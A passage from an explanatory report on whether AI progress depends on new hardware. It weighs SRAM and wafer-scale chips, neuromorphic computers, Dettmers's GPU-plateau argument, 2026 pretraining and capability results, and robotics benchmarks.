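Nvidia's purchase of Groq's technology may be stronger evidence that these designs are useful, since Nvidia already sold the leading alternative. It put the Groq chip on its roadmap in place of a planned GPU, the Rubin CPX. In August, Nvidia announced that the Groq racks were in full production and that Nebius would be the first AI cloud to use them. On 1 December, Nvidia and Cerebras announced that they would also combine their machines, with Nvidia's GPUs processing the prompts and Cerebras's wafers generating the answers. Cerebras has a similar arrangement with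 AMD.

In each of these partnerships, GPUs keep the work that needs a lot of arithmetic or memory, and the SRAM chips take over decode. Patel and Singh cite an estimate that GPUs still bring in about 80% of AI accelerator revenue.

### The same models, sooner

GPT-5.6 Sol is faster on a wafer than on a GPU, but no more capable. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports that when Cerebras tested the model on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, the wafer-based Ultrafast mode finished 5.6 times faster than the GPU mode with no loss of quality. If the model wrote 14 times faster, the rest of the job, such as running tools, must have taken about 12% of the original time. Even if the model had written instantly, the whole job would have been less than nine times faster.

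GPUs have the advantage in memory capacity. A Rubin rack holds 20.7 TB, and matching that would take about 470 Cerebras wafers or 41,000 Groq chips. 虎嗅 describes Cerebras's market value as a bet that developers will soon be able to compress the ability of a trillion-weight model into 120 billion weights, small enough to fit in its chips' memory. At 4 bits each, those weights would still take up 60 GB, which needs two wafers. Er maintains that the design scales smoothly to larger models, and OpenAI's use of it for a leading model is some evidence for this. However, each extra wafer adds to the cost.

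Generating a billion tokens of reasoning would take about seven months at 54 tokens per second and 15 days at 750, a difference that could determine whether a task meets its deadline. These chips could also help produce a more capable model by speeding up reinforcement learning, but GPUs could still run that model at a lower speed.

A new kind of algorithm might change this, but it would not necessarily favour the chips now on sale. Groq's design depends on knowing in advance when each number will be needed. If general intelligence requires an algorithm in which each memory read depends on the result of the last, nobody could work out that timing in advance, and the Groq chip would lose much of its advantage.

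## What have brain-inspired, message-passing computers achieved?

Message-passing machines keep memory close to the arithmetic by giving each of their thousands of small cores its own memory, and a core works only when a message reaches it. These machines have simulated parts of the brain in real time and run small language models using little power. None has run a model nearly as capable as the best ones on GPUs.

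Oliver Rhodes, who works on brain-inspired computers at the University of Manchester, says that keeping data near the processor that uses it saves a lot of energy but limits which algorithms the machines can run (Scallan, 2026, *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*).

### The path of one spike

SpiNNaker2, a chip from Dresden and Manchester, has 152 small processors with 128 kilobytes of memory each. When a simulated neuron fires, the processor simulating it sends a 40-bit packet that contains a number identifying the neuron but no destination (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026, *The SpiNNaker2 chip*).

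A router in the middle of the chip looks up that number in a table of about 16,000 entries. The matching entry lists which cores on the chip should get a copy of the packet and which of the six links to neighbouring chips should carry one. The router on each chip that receives a copy does the same, so the packet branches as it travels and crosses each link only once, however many neurons lie beyond it.

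A receiving core puts the number in a queue. At the next tick, which typically comes every millisecond, the core wakes, finds which of its own neurons the sender connects to, and adds the strength of each synapse to that neuron's input. Any neuron that now has enough input fires, and its core sends a new packet. If too many spikes arrive, some cores fall behind the others, and the same simulation can give slightly different results each time it runs.

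Each link between neighbouring chips carries about 60 million packets, or under 1 GB, per second. A GPU's links carry thousands of times more data but work best with large blocks.

### SpiNNaker2, Loihi 2 and Hala Point

SpiNNaker2's cores are general-purpose processors, so programmers can write any neuron model in software. Intel's Loihi 2 has special circuits for neurons and synapses, so each chip can hold more neurons but supports fewer algorithms. Patel and Singh put Loihi 2's capacity at a million neurons and 120 million synapses.

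| Machine | Chips | Neurons | On-chip memory | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker2 chip | 1 | 150,000 | 20 MB | 0.24–2.2 W |
| Dresden installation | 35,000 | about 5 billion | 690 GB | up to 77 kW for the chips |
| Loihi 2 chip | 1 | 1 million | 31 MB | 1.5–2.5 W |
| Hala Point | 1,152 | 1.15 billion | 36 GB | up to 2.6 kW |

The Dresden total is the capacity of one chip multiplied by 35,000. Scholze and colleagues write that the software for using the whole installation is still in development, and that their spiking-network software cannot yet use each chip's external memory. Peddie (2026), in *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*, reports that the company selling these machines has built 70,000 chips and has 30 customers.

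Sandia National Laboratories in the United States received Hala Point in early 2024. It is about the size of a microwave oven, and Intel compares its neuron count to an owl's brain. But it has only about 110 synapses per neuron, while a human neuron has several thousand. Holding 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 780 Hala Points, which would draw up to 2 megawatts. Storing one byte for each synapse would take 350 Rubin GPUs, which would draw less than half as much power but read the stored synapses far more slowly.

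Hala Point reads its memory at 16,000 TB/s, not far below the rate of a Cerebras wafer. The links between its chips carry only 5 TB/s in total, or about 4 GB/s per chip, compared with 3,000 GB/s for a Rubin GPU. The machine therefore suits networks whose distant parts rarely need to exchange data.

Intel says its brain-inspired machine performs up to 15 trillion operations per second per watt. The test used a network with random noise as input, nine-tenths of its connections removed, and only about 10% of its neurons active. Intel also says the machine can process 380 trillion synapses per second. At two operations per synapse, that is less than a twentieth of the 20 quadrillion operations per second Intel advertises, so the larger figure probably includes operations the machine skipped. On ordinary dense matrices, SpiNNaker2, another brain-inspired design, performs 2.8 trillion operations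 per second per watt, about the same as Groq's first chip.

Scholze and colleagues also compared SpiNNaker2 with Nvidia's A100 on single layers of ordinary neural networks. For a small layer, SpiNNaker2 used 21 times less energy but took nine times as long. For a large matrix multiplication, it used four times as much energy and took 700 times as long, mostly because it had to fetch data from external memory.

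### Simulating brains

In *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* (2020), Rhodes and colleagues used the original SpiNNaker to simulate a square millimetre of cortex, with 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. It was the first machine to run this model in real time. The best supercomputer simulation took three times as long and the best GPU simulation twice as long. SpiNNaker used a tenth of the supercomputer's energy but about as much as the GPUs. But in 2022, Kurth and colleagues ran the same model faster than real time on conventional servers.

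More recently, Wang, Theilman and colleagues at Sandia (2025) put the full wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, with 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, on 12 Loihi 2 chips. The resulting model ran orders of magnitude faster than their simulations on conventional hardware. The chips have a nominal capacity of 1.4 billion synapses, but the fly's irregular wiring left most of it unused.

The largest brain simulations have run on conventional machines. In 2013, Japanese and German researchers used the 82,944 processors of Japan's K computer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2024), Lu and colleagues at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs.

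None of these simulations thinks. The Fudan model takes its wiring from brain scans, which show how strongly regions connect but not how strong each synapse is. Most of a person's knowledge presumably lies in those synaptic strengths. A better machine would run the model faster but would not supply that information.

### Language models on neuromorphic chips

An ordinary language model is a poor fit for a machine that saves energy by staying idle, because it uses every active weight to produce every token. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) chose a different kind of model, with 370 million weights. Its weights take only three values, so additions replace most multiplications. It also uses a fixed-size memory instead of a growing KV cache, so it doesn't slow down as the text gets longer.

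In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) then retrained the model to set small signals to zero, which lets the chip skip about three-quarters of the arithmetic. They calculated the speed of this sparse version from the earlier results rather than running it on the chips. The table gives speeds for one user and a 1,000-token text.

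| Machine | Model | Tokens per second | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 (preliminary estimate) | 370 million weights | 41.5 | 0.41 |
| Loihi 2 (projected) | sparse version | 224 | 0.075 |
| Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU | transformer, 400 million weights | 14.9 | 0.72 |
| H100 | same model as on Loihi 2 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| H100 | transformer, 370 million weights | 22.9 | 5.6 |

The H100 was strangely slow. At 16 bits each, 370 million weights take up 0.74 GB, which an H100 can read about 4,500 times per second. It ran at less than 1% of that rate, so memory bandwidth was not the limit. The software probably spent most of its time starting thousands of tiny operations. An H100 also normally serves many users at once, which divides the energy among them. When reading a 16,000-token prompt, the H100 was 13 times faster than Loihi 2 and used a quarter as much energy per token.

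The model ported to Loihi 2 averaged 39.6% on six standard language tests, compared with 51.1% for Qwen2, a transformer with 500 million weights that also ran on the Jetson. Making the model sparse lowered its score by about two more percentage points in Richter and colleagues' tests. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites better results for Loihi 2, with up to ten times less energy use than small GPUs and four times their throughput. According to Scholze and colleagues, another small language model used 18 times less energy on SpiNNaker2 than on an A100 but took eight times as long.

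Capacity is the next obstacle. *SpikeToken* (2026) concludes that neuromorphic hardware is not ready for large language models, because the models have more weights than the largest neuromorphic systems have synapses. By Intel's synapse count, a model with a trillion weights would need eight Hala Points. If each weight took a full byte, it would need about 28, whereas four Rubin GPUs could hold it. A large enough neuromorphic machine is therefore possible, but at a byte per weight the model would be spread over more than 30,000 chips with slow links between them.

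Many published energy savings are calculated rather than measured. *SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026) surveyed 17 papers on large spiking models and found none that had measured a model on neuromorphic hardware. Most had counted the additions and multiplied by the energy of one addition, 0.9 picojoules. But a chip must also read a weight from memory for each addition, which takes about 23 picojoules on Loihi 2. In Oh and Lee's simulations, three image-recognition models used 30 to 78 times as much energy as their papers had estimated. Oh and Lee did not measure real chips either, and their simulator badly underestimated the power of one published workload. They also did not test whether the spiking models would still beat ordinary networks.

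### Does a brain need a different machine?

Mishra argues that GPUs are structurally unsuited to emulating a brain, and gives three reasons. One is that chips are flat. Wires between two halves of a brain can cross a surface, but wires between two halves of a flat chip can cross only a line. For *N* neurons with *F* connections each, Mishra derives an overhead that grows as *N*^(1/6) × *F*, and puts it at 4.6 million extra data movements per neuron at each time step. That figure is ten times too high, because the paper gives *N*^(1/6) as 660 for the brain's 86 billion neurons, when it is about 66. The formula also leaves out a constant, so it describes only how the overhead grows. Loihi 2 is just as flat as a GPU, so the argument applies to it too.

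Memory bandwidth is a better argument for brain-inspired computers. If a machine simulates 86 billion neurons that each fire once a second, and each spike updates 7,000 synapses at 8 bytes per synapse, it has to move 4.8 × 10¹⁵ bytes per second. That is 1,400 times the bandwidth of one H100 and 250 times that of one Rubin GPU. Mishra adds that GPUs reach only 1–10% of their peak bandwidth when the data are scattered, so the simulation would need between 2,500 and 25,000 Rubin GPUs, which is still fewer than a 100-megawatt site holds.

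The remaining reason is energy. Mishra estimates that an emulation would draw between 60 kilowatts and 6 megawatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts. The estimate assumes that an H100 uses 60 picojoules per multiplication and addition, but the chip's rated speed and 700-watt power imply about 1.4 picojoules. Scattered work would keep the chip far below its rated speed, so its actual energy use is hard to estimate. A large AI company could afford even 6 megawatts.

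Mishra's argument concerns only brain emulation. *Creating Intelligence* more boldly proposes that intelligence runs on associative memory, which finds information from part of its content, as a few notes can bring back a whole song. The memory is a network that represents each item as a small set of active neurons. If 20 of 2,000 neurons are active, there are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ possible sets, so the network will almost never confuse two unrelated items. It learns by switching connections on, can store an item after one exposure, and takes the same time to find it however many others it holds.

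The in-memory hardware proposed for this method is hypothetical, but the core program is only 50 lines long, so its supporters can test the idea on ordinary computers first. *Creating Intelligence* presents basic language ability as a goal for future work, so there is little evidence yet that the method can compete with large neural networks.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the key methods by the end of the 1980s, but processors of the time ran them badly, and most of the field worked on other approaches. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, another group did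 similar work with a handful of GPUs.

Researchers could now be overlooking a better algorithm in the same way, because it runs poorly on GPUs. If GPUs run a new method at 1% of their usual efficiency, it must need 100 times less arithmetic than the standard method to run as fast. Richter and colleagues' sparse model, for example, skips three-quarters of the multiplications, but at scattered places. GPU threads work in lockstep, so a researcher with only GPUs would see a model that was slightly less accurate and hardly any faster.

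A much better learning method should show its advantage in a small experiment, even if it runs slowly on GPUs. GPUs can also simulate sparse networks the size of the brain, if somebody pays for the wasted arithmetic. But small experiments would miss a method whose advantage appears only at large scale. Few people, for example, would have guessed what language models could do from versions with a million weights. To discover such an advantage, somebody would have to spend a great deal on an unproven method, and using GPUs would make the experiment unusually expensive.

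The lack of a good training method is a more serious problem for neuromorphic machines than the lack of chips. The standard method, backpropagation, depends on tiny changes in the weights affecting the error. But a spike either happens or doesn't, so most tiny changes have no effect. Researchers therefore treat the spike as a smooth curve during training, usually on GPUs, and then move the trained network to the neuromorphic chip. Scholze and colleagues did this with a network that recognizes hand gestures. It was 94% accurate in the original software and 92% on SpiNNaker2, where it was given a shorter part of each recording.

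Some networks have learned on the chips themselves. SpiNNaker2 trained a small spiking network using 31% as much energy per step as an RTX 4070 gaming card. In *All On-Board* (2026), a Loihi 2 chip learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. A GPU running standard software used about a thousand times as much energy on the task, though this was not a direct comparison. These tasks are tiny, and no on-chip method has yet been shown to learn as well as backpropagation on large problems. Finding one might justify building much larger machines.

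### Insuring against the wrong hardware

For a company spending $100 billion on GPUs, even a small chance that they are the wrong machines matters. The essayist Gwern Branwen considers this risk in *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, though his concern is that training might become highly serial, not that it might need brain-like sparsity. If training took millions or billions of small steps that had to happen in order, a few dozen GPUs would do all the useful work, and adding more would only slow them down.

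Gwern imagines a chip that completes each step 50 times faster than the best GPU. Its owner could train a model in six months that would take a competitor with GPUs 25 years. Gwern puts the chance of such a shift below 25% and expects AGI to come from large GPU data centres, but thinks the risk justifies spending at least $100 million on insurance.

The insurance Gwern suggested is an option to buy future Cerebras chips, not neuromorphic ones. SpiNNaker2's cores run at 150 to 300 megahertz, about a tenth of a laptop's speed, so they would be a bad choice for a long chain of dependent steps. A company would therefore need different hardware to insure against serial training than against a sparse, brain-like algorithm. The Cerebras option has also become more expensive. The company was worth about $4 billion when Gwern wrote and has since gone public at $60 billion.

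## Are GPUs near their limit, and have they been enough so far?

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued that GPUs have almost stopped improving and that progress in AI will soon slow with them. Dan Fu, who leads work on GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later that developers waste most of the computing power they already have. A year on, performance per dollar is rising slowly, but models trained on GPUs and similar chips have still improved quickly, and most of their remaining weaknesses don't look like hardware problems.

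### Dettmers's argument

Dettmers starts from the point that a computer has to bring distant pieces of information together before it can combine them. Smaller transistors make the combining more efficient, but by Dettmers's account the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance. For example, a processor's caches all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their data sit farther from the arithmetic units. Dettmers writes that a chip performing 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would be easy to make but useless, because no memory could keep up with it.

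Delay in a plain wire does grow with the square of its length. But chip designers break long wires up with amplifiers, which makes the delay grow roughly in proportion to length, so the penalty is milder than Dettmers suggests.

The next premise is that equal steps of progress in a field need exponentially more resources. For years GPUs improved exponentially, which kept the cost of each step roughly constant. Dettmers thinks this ended around 2018, when GPUs reached their best performance per unit of cost. After that, manufacturers added features that can each be added only once: 16-bit numbers, circuits that multiply small matrices directly, HBM, hardware for copying blocks of data, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Dettmers, whose research helped establish which number formats work best, expects any further change of format to trade memory against speed.

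That left improvements to whole racks and data centres, which Dettmers expected to run out in 2026 or 2027. Without further gains from better chips, each step would cost exponentially more, and he thought only one or two years of scaling remained. He did not expect a better algorithm to help much either, because he considers the transformer, the design behind today's language models, close to the physical optimum.

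Like Dettmers, advocates of brain-like computers stress the time and energy needed to move data, but he does not propose a different kind of computer. He thinks human brains have also reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support larger brains for both herself and her baby.

Dettmers also requires AGI to do physical work, which he describes as the largest part of the economy. He expects robots to have little effect because data from the physical world are expensive to collect and factories have already automated the tasks that are profitable to automate. This part of his argument doesn't apply to an AGI that does only cognitive work.

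The largest gap in the argument is that Dettmers never estimates how much more progress AGI would take. If each step needs ten times the resources of the last, it matters a great deal whether two steps remain or twenty. Physics alone also can't rule out a machine that thinks as well as a person, since the brain does so on 20 watts.

### Did price-performance peak in 2018?

Gaming cards offer a simple test because Nvidia publishes their prices. The table compares Nvidia's top mainstream gaming cards of 2018 and 2025, using launch prices and the company's specifications.

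| | RTX 2080 Ti (2018) | RTX 5090 (2025) | Gain | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,199 | $1,999 | | |
| 16-bit matrix arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | 57 | 210 | 3.7× | 2.2× |
| Memory | 11 GB | 32 GB | 2.9× | 1.7× |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.62 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 2.9× | 1.7× |

Adjusting for inflation would raise the last column by about a quarter. Performance per dollar therefore did not peak in 2018, but it only about doubled in more than six years, whereas doubling every two years would have produced a ninefold gain. Progress did slow, but Dettmers exaggerates how much.

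Data-centre chips have improved more, although their prices are harder to establish. The V100 of 2017 performed 125 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s and read its memory at 0.9 TB/s. A Rubin chip does 32 times as much arithmetic per second and has 21 times the memory bandwidth. A V100 cost roughly $10,000, so a Rubin chip would offer less bandwidth per dollar only if it cost more than $200,000. For comparison, H100s sold for about $25,000.

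The latest improvement was also larger than Dettmers's essay suggests. Rubin has 1.8 times the 16-bit speed of the B200 and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth. Much of the gain came from better HBM, for which Dettmers had made an exception.

Better chips are only one source of progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained small models using the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. These gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44, far more than the gaming card's twofold gain per dollar.

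The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a fifty-millionth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Patel and Han warn that carefully selecting data may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well. They also think the main benefit of better designs has been to make larger clusters usable. Even so, the results are evidence against Dettmers's claim that better GPUs drove almost all innovation in AI.

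### How much computing power goes unused?

Fu replies that leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity and that inference often uses less than 10%, according to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025). Together AI rents out GPUs, so it has an interest in the answer, but the claim can be checked against DeepSeek's published figures.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.66 million chip-hours. At 6 FLOP per token for each of the 37 billion weights in use, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3.4 × 10¹⁴ per second for each chip. This is 17% of the chip's rated speed with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for most of the work, and 35% of its rated speed with 16-bit numbers. Fu's figure is about right, but part of the unused capacity comes from switching to the faster 8-bit format, whose full speed is hard to reach.

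If developers could use every chip perfectly, they would get five times as much computation from the same hardware. That gain equals roughly one year of growth in training compute at the rate since 2020. Fu also recommends training with 4-bit numbers, which would increase the gain. A Rubin chip does 4-bit arithmetic almost nine times as fast as 16-bit, but developers would have to keep the lower precision from harming the model.

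The unused capacity in inference is harder to recover because it comes mainly from GPUs waiting for memory during decode, the problem Dettmers describes. Better software can still recover some of it, and Dettmers thinks such software could let small operators run a model with 300 billion weights as efficiently as OpenAI runs its own.

Fu's other main point is that the models of 2025 were trained on old hardware, so the effect of newer clusters, with more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs, had yet to appear. This prediction was tested the following year.

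### Did progress slow in 2026?

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a vast amount of text. Researchers measure how well it predicts using the pretraining loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss means better predictions.

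OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the evaluation group METR, calculate that the loss on OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

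The record from 2023 to 2025 partly supports Dettmers. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Models still became more capable in that time, mostly through reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists their scores on a capability index as 127 and 149. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April 2026 and attributed it to reasoning models.

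The sudden improvement since early 2026 may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI's change in how it divides text into tokens came with GPT-4o in 2024, too early to explain a change of pace in 2026. Broader capability indexes show no matching break. In December, METR researchers hypothesised that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

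The forum user gw offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research on much larger clusters all at once. If so, the record fits Fu's claim that models lag behind hardware. It also suggests the new pace will not last, because the gain from catching up comes only once.

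Dettmers's deadline of one or two years has not fully passed. But he called the gains from scaling in 2025 unimpressive, and in 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss fell at the fastest rate on record. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and it also falls over time.

### New mathematics, and the chips behind it

The strongest evidence of what GPU clusters can do comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live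 Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

Together those agents worked for 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. By working in parallel, which is how GPU clusters work best, they solved a problem that no single agent could have solved in 88 hours. An agent writing nonstop at 160 tokens per second would have produced about 50 million tokens in those 88 hours, so the cluster was also fast enough for long chains of reasoning.

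The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had more human help with the central idea than OpenAI acknowledges, but they still had to turn it into a computer-checked proof.

All the evidence on training hardware points to conventional chips. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had trained GPT-5.3-Codex on Nvidia's GB200 racks, which each connect 72 Blackwell GPUs. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs. Anthropic uses Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which, like the other two, multiply matrices and have HBM beside them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public models in late 2026, were almost certainly trained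 on the same kinds of hardware.

The dates also fit Fu's idea of a lag. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, and Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement in OpenAI's pretraining to GPT-5.3, almost two years later. Better data and methods arrived over the same period, so the timing cannot show how much the chips contributed.

These results also did not require the largest possible machine. The largest known training run was still far below the size at which H100 clusters would start to lose efficiency, and even further below the latency wall.

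### Ordinary office work

The same models do worse at ordinary office work. Epoch AI tested six of them on tasks from its own staff's work, including research planning and graphic design, and judged the results as it would an employee's. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

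Scores on such work are rising, at least for some models. When an Epoch AI researcher tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. If that round and the next are comparable, Anthropic's best score then rose by 17 percentage points in about three weeks, while OpenAI's did not change.

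These failures look more like training problems than hardware problems. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 both run on GPU-class accelerators and roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index, yet they are 17 points apart on real work. A faster machine could produce more drafts in the same time, but a model that ranks its own first draft above a better one would still select the wrong one. Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies AI at work, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI" (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

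### Learning on the job

People keep learning from their work, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. One way around this is to let the model write notes and read them later. In a robotics test described in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practised a task five times before ten scored attempts. It could keep only the notes and code it had written, and every scored attempt started from a fresh copy of them. Keeping notes needs no special hardware, but the model can carry over only what it can put into words or code.

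Changing the weights can also take little hardware. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), Dettmers describes retraining a model with 32 billion weights on a company's private code. After a couple of GPU-days of training, it matches or beats the larger model that produced its training examples when working on that code. The team developed the method on 32 GPUs and later had 96.

Hardware would matter more if every user's copy of a large model kept learning separately, because a Rubin rack has enough memory for only about 20 copies of a model with a trillion one-byte weights. Developers can avoid needing most of this extra memory by keeping the main weights fixed and training a small set of additional weights for each user. If each set took up 1% as much memory as the model, or 10 GB, the rack could hold one shared model and nearly 2,000 personal sets, but it would have no room left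 for users' contexts.

Whether such small additions could hold years of experience depends on learning methods. Neural networks also tend to lose old skills when they train on new material, a learning-method problem that engineers can reduce but have not eliminated. A chip that updated its memory in place, as the brain does, would make continual learning more efficient, but it would still need a method for selecting which experiences to learn from and keeping new lessons from damaging old ones.

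### Can a large model control a robot in real time?

Hardware is more plausibly the obstacle for robots, because they must respond in real time. One forum commenter argued that even 800 H100s might be too slow for a robot with human abilities, which would have to process camera images, build a three-dimensional picture from them, reason about it and choose a movement before the situation changed. The commenter conceded that a laser scanner, which measures distances directly, might save enough time to make it work.

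机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that a four-legged robot ran for only five seconds under the direct control of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of GPT-6.2 Astra, because the model could not keep up with the required 50 commands per second. Each command has to arrive within 20 milliseconds, which is enough time for a chip producing 160 tokens per second to generate three tokens, or for a Cerebras system producing 750 to generate 15. Neither leaves any time for reasoning, and if the model is remote, the network takes up some of the 20 milliseconds too.

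Engineers usually avoid this problem by dividing the work. Astra did much better when it chose where a robot's gripper should go and let a simple program work out the joint movements. It put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. 机器之心 attributes the failures with the puzzle piece to weak control of contact and force.

Google DeepMind's newest robot system, which Carolina Parada announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), divides the work between two AI models. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. One model kept track of the job while the other moved a humanoid robot's arms and hands. The robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, with a 96% success rate. Google has not disclosed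 how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or whether it kept pace with the line.

The trial is modest evidence against Dettmers's view that factories have little left to automate, but one failure in 25 could be costly on a real production line. In laboratory tests, the new model closed a toolbox 93% of the time, a task its predecessor had never completed, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

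General-purpose language models are catching up with specialized robot models. In Artificial Analysis' simulation of a humanoid robot, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, and Astra never failed at fitting parts from a conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Since the same model on the same hardware can always succeed at one task and consistently fail at another, speed is unlikely to be the only reason for the failures.

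Tests on physical robots support the same conclusion. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test in which two-armed robots attempted 16 tasks 30 times each. The success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model could unfold a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 attempts. A new kind of computer is unlikely to explain a gain made in two months, so most of it probably came from better training.

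Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) shows how frequent failures can make a model look slow. On the hardest tasks in one benchmark, the best language model succeeds about one time in ten. Including failed attempts, it needs about 30 minutes and $115 worth of tokens for each completed task. Each attempt takes only about three minutes and costs about $12, so a model that always succeeded would be about ten times faster and cheaper per completed task on the same chips. Playground projects a success rate of about nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continues, and about one in four at the slower pace of the past two years.

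Three minutes is still slow for many household tasks. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra paused for seconds at a time between movements. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports that when the data-labelling company Toloka used Astra to control a two-armed robot, engineers had to adjust for the delay, and each attempt cost about $5. But Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder object-selection test, compared with 30% for conventional control software.

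Astra is also far too large to run on a robot's own computer. Williams writes that a robot would probably still need a small local model in case its internet connection failed, and researchers disagree about how much that model would have to do. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could both reason and control movement well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts Astra will take over, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. If Shen is right, robots will need fast, efficient onboard chips, and this is where neuromorphic hardware could be most useful. GPU clusters would continue to do the planning.

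## Who can make and pay for the hardware?

Many companies can rent enough GPUs to train a good language model, but few can make the chips or afford a frontier cluster. The leading AI chips depend on machines from one Dutch company and memory from three manufacturers, and most are made by Taiwan's TSMC. China is building its own supply chain, but Huawei, its main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

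### From design to data centre

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design accelerators and pay a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, to manufacture them. The foundry prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with light, a process called lithography. It prints the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

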